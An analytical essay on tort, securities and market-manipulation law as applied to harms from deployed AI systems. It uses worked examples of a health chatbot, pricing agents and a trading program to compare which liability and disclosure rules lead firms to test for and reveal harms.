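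It is hard to ban punishment without also banning competition. A station that lowers its price after a rival's cut may be punishing the rival or simply trying to keep its customers. Telling the two apart requires checking what the agent does next, such as whether it returns to the high price once the rival does. Even then, the result depends on the other agent. In Keppo's experiments, the same model charged a high price against a patient rival and a lower one against an impatient rival. This is a good reason to define the offence by how the agent responds, which its owner can test and change, rather than by the final market price.

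In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Gina-Gail Fletcher argues that market manipulation law's focus on scienter leaves a gap when trading algorithms distort prices without anyone intending it, and that regulators should look at the harm instead. Her argument is strongest for learning programs like the fund's, because if liability requires intent, owners face the least legal risk from the programs they supervise least.

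EU law already works much like this. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, a trade or order can be market manipulation if it gives misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or secures an abnormal or artificial price, or is likely to do either. The article covers trading by algorithm and doesn't require intent for these forms of manipulation. A firm can avoid liability by proving that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator has accepted, but regulators have accepted very few.

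Intent still matters for criminal punishment, since a separate directive requires countries to criminalise only serious and intentional manipulation. For a company, the administrative fine alone can reach €15 million or 15% of annual turnover, and countries may set higher limits. This division seems sensible because it lets a regulator stop and penalise a harmful program without calling anyone at the fund a criminal.

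Artificial prices are hard to identify because every large order moves the market. A pension fund that sells €100 million of bonds in an afternoon may push the price down innocently. A regulator that does not inquire into purpose has to compare the trades with what an ordinary seller would have done. A court applying an effect-based rule therefore still has to judge behaviour, though it can do so from trading records without finding a guilty mind.

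### Strict liability for advanced AI

Some scholars want to extend strict liability to advanced AI whether or not it counts as a defective product. They start from an old rule about abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution, because careful blasting is still dangerous.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI systems. His main concern is disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A company with $20 billion in assets and insurance can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. Weil would make up the difference with punitive damages in smaller accidents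 that could have been far worse. If such an accident has a 2% chance of happening, a court would have to add $4.9 billion to the compensation to cover the missing $98 million. He would also require companies to carry liability insurance.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system modeled on the nuclear industry's. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would make claims simple but leave a deployer with no liability for a catastrophe it had helped to cause. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would also have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the system, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong.

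None of these proposals was designed for a harm like the chatbot's, which affects a hundred people one at a time, with no disaster to draw attention to them. The argument about dangerous activities is weaker for a health chatbot, which isn't dangerous in the way explosives are. The argument that the company should pay for the harm its product causes still applies.

### Useful systems, insurance and the unknowable

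Critics reply that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its AI causes without crediting it for the good. Suppose the chatbot also persuades 300 people a year to see a doctor sooner than they would have, while it delays 100. If each delay costs the company €50,000 in damages, it pays €5 million a year and can't charge the 300 people it helped. A company might shut down a free chatbot for this reason, even though users as a group are better off with it.

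Liability can drive companies out of a market, as happened with vaccines. In the mid-1980s, manufacturers faced more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three US manufacturers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people without proof of fault.

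Supporters of strict liability can fairly answer that €5 million spread over the chatbot's 2 million users is €2.50 each, and that a clearer message about urgent symptoms might avoid much of the cost. If the service can't survive, an industry fund like the one Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose could pay instead, and the Product Liability Directive expressly permits such funds for victims who can't recover from anyone. The objection is much weaker for the petrol agents, since much of their value to the stations is the extra money motorists pay.

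Insurers worry that one flawed update could affect every company that uses the same model at once. They can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same day. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union evidently saw the risk, because they told the Commission to report on the availability of insurance when it reviews the Directive.

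The correlation is a serious problem for catastrophes and for models that thousands of firms share. The health chatbot's ordinary harm is easier to insure, because insurers understand steady losses such as a hundred claims a year from 2 million users, provided somebody has measured them. An insurer would have good reason to insist on that measurement before setting a price.

The last objection, which defeated *Beshada*, is that liability can't improve a company's behaviour if the company could never have discovered the danger. That is true of the particular danger, but a company can take precautions without knowing what will go wrong. Before it has any evidence, it decides how many people to expose, and it can begin with 50,000 users instead of 2 million. It can also keep enough data to notice problems that nobody has imagined. These precautions cost money, and a company that took all of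 them would still be liable for the harm, so supporters of strict liability must also argue that the company should bear the loss rather than the patient. That seems reasonable for injuries, but less obviously so when the loss is a few cents on a litre of petrol.

### From the clinic to the petrol station

If a chatbot harms a patient in Finland during its first month on the market, the company can't argue that science had no way to discover the defect. In Germany it can, and the argument might succeed if the court thinks that discovering the defect required data only a launched product could supply. Two years later, with millions of outcomes to compare, the argument would probably fail in Germany too. In both countries, the patient doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless, but he still has to convince a court that the chatbot is defective. He also has to show that it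 caused his harm, even though eight out of nine such patients would have waited anyway.

Strict rules expose the fund to more risk than the health company. If its benchmark or the instruments it trades fall under EU law, a regulator can build a case from the trading records alone by showing that the fund traded at a loss, at the times that set the benchmark, and in the direction that benefited its contracts. The fund can't defend itself against the administrative charge by saying that nobody there thought of the strategy. It could argue that the trades had a legitimate purpose, but that would be hard to believe if they disappeared when the contracts were removed in a simulation. The traders on the other side may still struggle to get their money back, because the Regulation was written mainly for regulators to enforce.

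Whether the retailers face a fine depends on whether legislators adopt something like Harrington's ban. Each station earns €1,000 a day at the high price and €600 after a price war, so each gains €400 a day when the agents avoid one. A fine of €400 for each day would cancel that gain if the authority caught every violation. If it caught one in four, the fine would have to be €1,600. Garra's agents priced close to the competitive level once expected damages were deducted from their profits, so a retailer could deduct expected fines from its own agent's profits in the same way. It would first have to know which of its agent's responses were illegal, and no legislature has yet specified them.

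## Which standard makes a deployer investigate

A firm that has to pay for the harm its system does has a reason to look for that harm beforehand, as long as looking costs less than the liability it avoids. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, worked out which liability rules give firms that reason. In his model, a firm doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous but can pay to find out before deciding how careful to be. The firm is risk-neutral, so it considers a 10% chance of losing $1 million as bad as losing $100,000 for certain. It has no insurance but can afford any judgment, and courts make no mistakes.

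Most of these assumptions are false for real deployers, and dropping them changes the answer quite a lot. But it helps to see first what each standard does on its own.

### What testing costs the firm under each rule

Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous and will cause $1 million of harm if it is. A $20,000 test reveals whether it is dangerous, and a $150,000 fix removes the danger. If the firm launches the system without testing or fixing it, the harm averages $100,000. Fixing it without testing costs $150,000, which is worse. Testing first, and fixing the system only if it is dangerous, costs an average of $20,000 + 0.1 × $150,000 = $35,000. The test therefore saves society $65,000 on average.

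The firm looks at its own costs instead. Suppose it is liable only for dangers it actually knew about. If it doesn't test, it pays nothing, whatever the system does. If it tests, one time in ten it will find a danger and have to spend 150 on the fix or pay 1,000 in damages. Testing therefore costs the firm 35 on average. Even if the test were free, the firm would still spend an average of 15 on fixes, which it could avoid by not testing. Shavell therefore concludes that a firm may refuse information about risk no matter how cheap it is.

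Under strict liability, an untested system costs the firm 100 and a tested one costs it 35. These equal the costs to society, so whatever the numbers are, the firm tests exactly when society would want it to.

Negligence is more complicated because a court can judge a firm's care in several ways. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) distinguishes four. Under "actual information" negligence, the court asks whether the firm took sensible care given what it knew. A firm that knows only that the chance of danger is one in ten has no reason to spend 150 to prevent an average harm of 100. It meets the standard without taking precautions, so it owes nothing and won't test for the danger.

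Under "complete" negligence, failing to become informed is itself a breach, so a firm that skipped the test pays for the harm. Under "unconditional" negligence, the court compares the firm with one that had the information. An informed firm would have fixed a dangerous system, so a firm that didn't is liable, whatever its reason. Under "conditional" negligence, the court first asks whether the information was worth getting. Here it was, so all three versions lead the firm to test. If the test had cost 90, testing first would have cost 105 on average, more than doing nothing. A firm that skipped such a test would owe nothing under the conditional version but would still have to pay under the unconditional one.

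Under a recklessness standard, the firm's liability depends on how the court judges the one-in-ten chance of harm that the firm knows about. If the court considers this a serious risk, and thinks it unjustified to run it when a test costs only 20, the firm faces the same 100 as under strict liability. If the court thinks one in ten is too small, not testing costs the firm nothing. Wilful blindness wouldn't help a claimant, since a 10% chance is far below the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. Under a subjective test, a firm that has never estimated the chance is still safer from liability than one that has.

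| Rule | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Does the firm test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability only for actual knowledge | 0 | 35 | No |
| Recklessness, if a 10% chance is too small | 0 | 35 | No |
| Recklessness, if a 10% chance counts | 100 | 35 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 35 | No |
| Negligence, if failing to test is a breach | 100 | 35 | Yes |
| Strict liability | 100 | 35 | Yes |

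Judging care by what the firm knew discourages testing only while the firm's suspicion is low. Suppose the firm puts the chance of danger at 20%. The average harm is now 200, more than the cost of the fix, so even an untested firm has to spend 150 to count as careful. Testing first costs an average of 20 + 0.2 × 150 = 50, so the firm will choose to test. Testing becomes the cheaper option when suspicion reaches 15%. Published research can therefore have some of the same effect as a stricter rule. If a medical journal reports that a similar chatbot delays care, the health company's suspicion may rise past that threshold.

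Kaplow and Shavell pointed out in a companion article in 1992 that some versions of negligence can cause too much testing. Extra care can cost more than the harm it prevents. In a numerical example in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), raising care from moderate to high costs 3 and prevents only 2 of expected harm. Negligence can lead to this kind of excess if, for example, the fix leaves 300 of the harm in place. Testing and fixing then costs society the price of the test plus 0.1 × (150 + 300) = 45, so a test is worth running only if it costs less than 55. But a firm that tests and fixes has met the standard of care and doesn't pay for the remaining 300. Under the unconditional version, it will spend up to 85 on a test to escape an average liability of 100. The excess disappears if courts charge a careless firm only for the 700 that the fix would have prevented, or if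 they first ask whether the test was worth running. For emergent effects, too much testing seems a less pressing worry than too little.

### What a court has to know about a missing test

If complete or conditional negligence works as well as strict liability, a legislature could simply tell courts to treat a missing test as a breach. The difficulty is how much the court then has to find out. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm, whereas under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much the defendant took. (In product liability cases, it also has to find a defect.)

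When a firm didn't run a test, the court has to reconstruct how likely the danger looked beforehand, what the test would have cost, how reliably it would have found the danger, and what the firm could have done about it. In the original example, the test is worth up to 0.1 × (1,000 − 150) = 85. US judges often use the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A judge who applied it mechanically to the test would get 100, because the calculation leaves out the cost of the fix. The error is small here, but if the fix cost 900, the judge would still get 100 when the test was worth at most 10.

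The same calculation shows when the health company should follow up its users. Suppose that comparing 4,000 users with 4,000 similar people costs €50 a person, or €400,000 in all, and that the chatbot's delays do €5 million of harm a year. Suppose also that a firmer message about urgent care would cost €500,000 and prevent half the delays for three years. The message would prevent €7.5 million of harm, for a net benefit of €7 million. The study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, so its expected value in that case is €5.6 million. The study is therefore worth running if the chance that the effect exists is above about 7%.

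A court would have to assess each of these figures, including a probability that the company is unlikely to have written down. By the time of the trial, everyone knows the harm happened, so it is hard to believe that 5% was a reasonable estimate.

It is even harder to judge how good a test was than whether it was run. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can't observe and so can't include in the standard of care. A negligence rule therefore gives the driver no reason to check often enough. Strict liability does give the driver a reason, because the driver pays for the crash whether or not a court could find fault.

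Tests of AI systems have many such hidden details, including how many times the firm ran each simulation. Suppose that in the worked example a test priced at 20 misses half of all dangerous systems. Under strict liability, the firm's total expected cost with this test is 20 + 0.05 × 150 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 77.5. The firm would still run it, and would pay up to 42.5 more for a test that missed nothing. Now suppose the firm is liable only if it didn't test, and the court can't tell a good test from a bad one. Even if both tests are priced at 20, the firm prefers the one that misses half the dangers, because each danger it finds costs it 150. Its total expected cost is 27.5 with that test and 35 with the thorough one.

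### Harm that the firm never pays for

Strict liability loses its advantage when the firm expects to avoid paying for much of the harm it does. If courts charge it for only a share *s* of that harm, not testing costs it 100*s* while testing still costs 35, so the firm stops testing once *s* falls below 35%.

If the share is between 15% and 35%, the firm would fix a danger it already knew about, because 150 is less than the damages it would expect. But the firm won't pay to find out whether there is a danger. An outsider who saw such a firm promptly fix known problems might conclude that liability was working well.

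Limited assets have a similar effect. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so a firm with assets of 300 has an average liability of only 30 and won't spend 35 to avoid it. It needs assets of at least 350 to make testing worthwhile. A parent company can deliberately create this situation by launching the chatbot through a subsidiary with little money. The two problems can also combine. A firm with assets of 600 that expects to pay in half of all cases has an average liability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30, so it won't test, though neither problem alone would have stopped it.

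Courts or legislators can make up for missed cases with higher damages. If the firm pays only a quarter of the time, damages of 1,400 instead of 1,000 are just enough to restore the incentive. But this works only if the firm can pay 1,400.

For the health chatbot, the share is probably far below 35% in the United States, even under strict liability, because hardly any patient could prove that the chatbot caused their harm. Strict liability would therefore give the company almost no reason to run its study, even though it looks best in the table.

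Unlike the firm in the example, the retailers and the fund profit from the effect that harms others. Suppose the dangerous system also earns the firm 1,000, which it would lose by fixing the system. Damages of 1,000 would only cancel that gain, so not testing would cost the firm nothing on average, while testing would cost it 35. Damages would have to exceed 1,350 before the firm tested. Triple damages, which US antitrust law already provides, would be enough if courts charged at least 45% of the harm. But the two petrol retailers would owe no antitrust damages because they have no agreement, so a retailer that tests and corrects its pricing agent gives up money it could lawfully keep.

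### How insurance changes the decision

Shavell's 1992 model leaves out liability insurance, which most businesses have. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add it. They assume that firms dislike risk, and that insurers charge a fair price and can see both how careful a firm is and whether it has informed itself.

In the worked example, an untested firm under strict liability can buy full cover for 100 and pay nothing more. A firm that tests will spend 20 if the system is safe and 170 if it is dangerous. The average is still 35, but the firm has traded a certain cost for a gamble on the test result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk", and a firm that dislikes it enough will buy insurance and not test. They find that under strict liability even a cautious firm has a reason to inform itself if it has no insurance, but may not if it has ordinary insurance.

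Classification risk matters less the more the test saves. If the test saves 65, only an extraordinarily cautious firm would refuse it. On a standard model of risk aversion, the firm would have to be willing to pay nearly 80 to avoid winning or losing 100 on a coin toss. But if the test cost 80 and so saved only 5, a firm willing to pay about 20 to avoid that bet would refuse the test. Classification risk is therefore a reason to expect firms to do too little expensive testing, such as long studies of patients, but it probably doesn't stop them from running a cheap simulation.

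Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a better insurance policy that can remove the problem. Every firm pays the same premium, and the insurer gives money back to those that learn they are dangerous and take the extra care. In the example, the insurer would charge each tested firm 15 and pay for the fix whenever the test found a danger. The firm would then spend 35 whether or not the test found one, so it would have no reason to fear the result.

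The results for negligence follow from which firms escape liability. If courts judge care by what the firm knew, insurance makes no difference, because a firm that hasn't tested already owes nothing. An insured firm has a stronger reason to test under complete negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that tests and takes due care doesn't pay for any remaining harm. Under conditional negligence, information never makes the firm worse off.

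A more ordinary danger is an insurer that doesn't ask about testing. If the premium is 100 whether or not the firm has tested, testing costs the firm an extra 35 and saves it nothing. The firm may not care much about losing in court either. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors paid anything from their own pockets. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging a firm with a bad record more the next year, but a firm gets a bad record only if somebody traces the harm to it.

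But the insurer now bears the loss the firm would otherwise have borne, so it has a reason to demand the test. This could also correct the problem of limited assets. Shavell has compared banning liability insurance with making it compulsory when firms may be unable to pay for the harm they do. Suppose a firm with assets of 200 must buy full cover before it launches. Without insurance, its average liability was 20 and it didn't test. If the insurer charges 100 to cover an untested system and nothing for one that has passed the test or received the fix, the firm will test. If the insurer can't tell these systems apart, compulsory cover compensates the victims but gives the firm no reason to look for the danger.

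### Evidence from chemicals

Shavell's result is theoretical, and whether firms avoid learning about their own risks is an empirical question. The most detailed evidence comes from the chemical industry, which has a long record of late discoveries. Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that US courts have made ignorance the rational choice for chemical manufacturers. People exposed to a chemical may develop cancer decades later, and they can't sue successfully without research that connects the chemical to the disease. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, and if it does none, probably nobody will.

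This weakens the case for strict liability more than charging the firm for only a small share of the harm would, because the share now depends on whether the firm tests. Suppose no victim in the worked example can prove anything without the firm's test results. Even under strict liability, not testing then costs the firm 0 and testing costs it 35, so the firm has the same incentive not to test as under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge.

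The firm has even less reason to test if the system is already in use. Suppose a dangerous system has already done harm of 1,000 and will do another 1,000 if nobody fixes it. If the test results reach the victims, testing costs the firm 135 on average (20 for the test, 15 for the fix and 100 for the past harm), while not testing still costs nothing.

The main figures in Wagner's article come from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. It found no toxicity information for about 80% of an estimated 48,523 chemicals on the market without special regulation. None of these chemicals had enough information for a full health hazard assessment. Firms had tested chemicals produced in large quantities no more often than the rest, although more people were presumably exposed to them. By contrast, information was missing for only 25% of drug ingredients and 38%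 of pesticide ingredients, which generally need regulatory approval before sale. This comparison suggests that the gap was not mainly a failure of science.

Wagner also examined 43 chemicals and found that patents typically mentioned a chemical ten to a thousand times as often as scientists had studied its toxicity. This is weaker evidence of too little testing than it looks, because Wagner drew the chemicals from a list of substances with little toxicity information, and because a few dozen good studies may settle whether a chemical is safe, however many commercial uses it has. The correlation of only 0.09 between patents and long-term animal studies is stronger evidence, since the two should have risen together if manufacturers had tested in proportion to what they invested in a chemical. But the correlation between patents and studies of human populations was 0.6, which points the other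 way, although nearly all the researchers behind the human studies for which Wagner could check worked at universities or research institutes.

Wagner acknowledges that none of this proves liability law caused the ignorance. Manufacturers had other reasons not to test. Customers assumed products were safe and wouldn't pay extra for proof, competitors could use the results for free, and managers could expect to have moved on before any harm appeared. Some firms may have tested in secret, though Wagner doubts this was common.

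Later work gives a better reason to suspect deliberate avoidance. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms resist producing incriminating information and also spend money to discredit public research. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), Wagner describes a "playbook" of such strategies that academics have reconstructed, particularly in the biomedical field. A firm might skip a test to save money, but it would pay to attack somebody else's only if it expected the knowledge itself to harm it.

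### How far the chemical evidence applies to AI

The health chatbot closely resembles the untested chemicals because its harm is rare and leaves no distinctive mark, and because the company controls the records that could reveal it. Wagner makes a similar distinction among chemicals, applying the argument to diseases with many possible causes, and much less to immediate injuries or to rare diseases that point to a particular product.

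The fund's case is different, because its losses and gains appear in its own accounts within days. Pricing agents are also different, because university researchers found their effects by buying access to the models, without retailers' help. An outsider can't easily find the effects of a chemical whose composition is a trade secret, or of a chatbot whose users' medical outcomes only the company can follow.

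Testing an AI system can also be far cheaper than testing a chemical. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, at least 20,000 times what Garra spent on testing pricing agents. But a low price doesn't guarantee that deployers will test. Under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge, the firm in the worked example refuses even a free test because it fears the result. A low price encourages testing under the other rules, and it makes the failure to test harder to excuse.

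Competitors' free use of test results may be less of a problem for AI than it was for chemicals. A toxicity study is equally useful to every maker of the same substance, but a pricing agent's behaviour depends on its setup, so a rival with a different setup would still have to run its own tests.

Some US courts already address missing evidence by shifting the burden of proof, on both negligence and causation, to a defendant that destroyed records the claimant needed. A company that never collected the records is usually better off than one that destroyed them, although the claimant is in the same position either way. Lin (2010) would go further and treat a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, so that a court could order testing before anyone could prove an injury.

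In the worked example, not testing would again cost 100 instead of 0 if courts presumed causation against a firm that had skipped a reasonable test. The Product Liability Directive's presumptions for complex cases could have much the same effect on the health company. At €50,000 each, claims for all 900 delays would total €45 million, which would give the company an obvious reason to spend €400,000 on a study.

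## Which standard makes a deployer disclose what it finds

Suppose the health company runs the €400,000 study, finds that its chatbot delays care for one in 40 users with urgent symptoms, and adds the firmer message. It still has to decide whether to tell anyone. A user who is waiting for chest pain to pass would benefit from knowing, as would doctors and other companies with similar chatbots. But the study is also the best evidence a claimant could have, because it shows what the chatbot did and that the company knew about it from then on.

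Fixing the chatbot prevents only future harm, so the company can still lose money by publishing its study. Suppose the chatbot has already done €10 million of harm, and claimants would recover 5% of that without the study but 40% with it. Publishing would then cost the company €3.5 million, even under strict liability.

### When customers can read silence

Economists have argued that firms will disclose their results voluntarily. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, trace this argument to two 1981 articles, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

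Suppose four companies sell health chatbots by subscription, and the chatbots do an average of €0, €10, €20 and €30 of harm per user each year. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the four figures but not which company has which, and they reduce the price they will pay by the amount of harm they expect. If all four companies keep quiet, customers assume the average, €15. The companies at €0 and €10 can charge more if they publish, so they do. Customers now know that a silent company is at €20 or €30 and assume €25, so the company at €20 publishes too. Customers can then infer that the remaining company is at €30, even if it stays silent.

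The argument assumes that customers know every company has a result. Polinsky and Shavell drop that assumption in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Suppose there are many such companies, spread evenly over the four levels of harm, and half of them have never tested because a test would cost them too much, but customers can't tell which half. If the tested companies at €0 and €10 publish, two-thirds of the silent companies are untested, with an average harm of €15, and one-third are hiding a harm of €20 or €30. Customers therefore expect a harm of about €18.33 from a silent company. A company at €20 would now lose by publishing, and one at €30 gains nearly €12 per user by keeping quiet.

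A company that has run no tests would like to prove that it isn't hiding a result, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't. An outside auditor could confirm that a study exists, but could hardly rule out a hidden one.

The argument has other weak points. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum also find that a firm has less incentive to disclose if even a small share of its customers always assume a product is safe. The deployer of a free chatbot has no price to raise after publishing a good result. The motorists and the traders on the other side of the fund's contracts don't choose the agent that harms them, so neither the retailers nor the fund would win customers by publishing a good result.

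### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A law could simply require companies to publish whatever they find. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms would then learn less about their products.

In the example, an untested company that keeps quiet loses €18.33 per user. If it tests, it has a one-in-four chance of being able to publish €0 and the same chance of publishing €10. Otherwise it keeps quiet and loses €18.33 as before. Its average loss falls to €11.67, so a test is worth €6.67 per user to the company. Now suppose the law requires disclosure and companies obey it. Customers take silence to mean that a company hasn't tested, and they assume €15. A company that tests and publishes also loses €15 on average, so the test is worth nothing to it. (In the full model, a firm can adjust its price and sales to the result, so a test keeps some value, but always less than under voluntary disclosure.)

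Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is voluntary, firms do more tests and publish more good results, so customers buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. But firms hide bad results, and untested products look worse than they are.

For emergent effects, that advantage seems modest, because people most need the bad results. But the model leaves out a benefit of secret testing. Firms in the model choose their precautions before they learn how harmful the product is, so they can't fix what they find. A real company might quietly fix the chatbot, and its users would benefit from a study they never heard about.

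The conflict disappears if the state can require the right tests as well as disclosure, but regulators rarely know enough to do this thoroughly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

### Disclosure under each standard

Polinsky and Shavell assume that, under negligence, firms take the care courts require and therefore owe nothing. Customers bear the remaining harm, so they care how dangerous the product is, and the firm still has a reason to hide bad results.

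Strict liability removes that reason to hide a risk, at least in theory. Customers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk, so a firm loses no sales by revealing it. If customers can protect themselves, the firm gains by publishing bad news. The health company would want to tell users with chest pain not to wait, because it would have to pay for any harm the delay caused.

This standard gives a deployer the best reason to disclose, but only if victims are paid. The chatbot's patients mostly can't prove causation, so they have to worry about the risk themselves, which again gives the company a reason to hide it. The same assumption limits Daughety and Reinganum's result about firms that discover a danger only after the sale. Such a firm says nothing if it faces no liability, but under strict liability or a duty to warn it issues a warning if the harm is serious enough, only because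 it expects to pay otherwise.

These models don't include standards that require knowledge, but the effect of publishing under such standards is fairly clear. A firm that publishes a bad result has supplied evidence of its knowledge, which is usually the hardest element to prove. A fund that publishes its simulation and switches the agent off has a strong answer to a charge of recklessness about later trades, while one that publishes and keeps trading has more or less confessed. Where the wrong is misleading investors, though, telling them the truth may be the defence.

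In the retailers' case, publication could further weaken price competition. If a station announces that its agent matches any price cut within the hour, its rival has little reason to cut prices. The CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) lists public announcements among the ways competitors can illegally signal their intentions to one another. A retailer whose simulation produces worrying results should probably take them to a competition authority rather than publish them.

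### What a listed company has to tell investors

US securities law already requires listed companies to describe the main factors that make an investment risky, under Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. Item 303 also requires them to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

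Harm to other people therefore counts only if it is likely to affect the company's finances or otherwise matter to investors. The health company would almost certainly have to mention damages for delayed care if they could reach 25% of its annual sales, but it might not have to if they came to 0.25%, even though the same number of patients would have suffered.

Item 303 covers favourable trends too, which matters for the retailers. Suppose a listed chain of petrol stations sees its margins rise by a third after it installs pricing agents. It has to explain a change that large. If it has run the simulation, it knows that the higher margin depends on how rivals' agents respond and could vanish if a rival replaced its software. Investors would want to know that. If the chain never ran the simulation, it can honestly put the increase down to better pricing. (A private investment fund doesn't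 file these reports at all.)

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what investors can do when a company leaves out such a trend. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would cap sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its reports. In February 2018, it announced that its storage business had shrunk, partly because demand for the oil was falling, and its share price dropped 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by leaving out a trend that Item 303 required it to disclose.

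The Court unanimously held that pure silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), which bans untrue statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents only that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself, and section 11 still covers omissions from registration statements.

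After *Macquarie*, a company that has found a problem is safer saying nothing about the subject than offering reassurance. If the health company writes that it "closely monitors patient outcomes" and leaves out what it found, investors can argue that the statement is a half-truth.

Risk factors can create the same problem. In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet, Google's parent, said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue in 2021, because a company can mislead people by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

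Disclosure duties that depend on what a company knows therefore give it some reason not to investigate. The health company can truthfully write before its study that its chatbot "could" lead some users to delay care, but the same sentence may be misleading afterward. The Second Circuit also held in 2016 that Item 303 requires a company to disclose a trend only if it actually knows of the trend, not if it merely should have known.

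The deterrent is probably weak for most companies, though. These rules apply only to effects that are large relative to the business, and after *Macquarie*, a company that finds one and says nothing has less to fear from investors. As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, the weaker duty makes testing less risky and disclosure less likely.

SEC rules partly address deliberate ignorance by requiring listed companies to have procedures for getting relevant information to the managers who decide what to disclose. In 2023 the video-game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges that included a failure to collect and assess employees' complaints of misconduct across its business units. The SEC didn't have to show that the complaints were material. By that reasoning, a company that lists harm from its AI among its main risks should have some way of learning whether the harm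 is happening.

### Internal research in court

Claimants have used firms' own tests against them for decades. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and Ford's crash tests were an important part of the evidence.

The social-media trials of 2026 involved a great deal of such evidence. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Currier reproduces a CNBC article in which Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, says that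 Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict its public statements. The Los Angeles trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of knowing the risks to children and hiding them. The court heard about an internal document that described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026)). A former Meta data scientist testified about Instagram's reminder to take a break, which only two teenagers in a thousand used. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the witness as saying that Meta's core metrics were the reason it rejected a proposal to turn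 the reminder on by default. Less than ten days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026)).

The research did the most damage when it contradicted a public statement or when a company had decided not to act on it. That is some comfort to a deployer that investigates honestly and fixes what it finds. But the health company is particularly at risk from state suits over misleading statements. A state generally doesn't have to prove which patient the chatbot harmed, so the one-in-nine problem that protects the company from patients' suits wouldn't protect it from an attorney general's. If the company calls its chatbot safe, having the study in its files increases its legal risk.

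Some evidence suggests that Meta cut back its research because of such exposure. According to the CNBC article, it began to restrict its research teams after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal findings in 2021. Court documents unsealed in October 2026 show that Meta rejected internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health (Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*). A senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because a famous leak had shown him how people could misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

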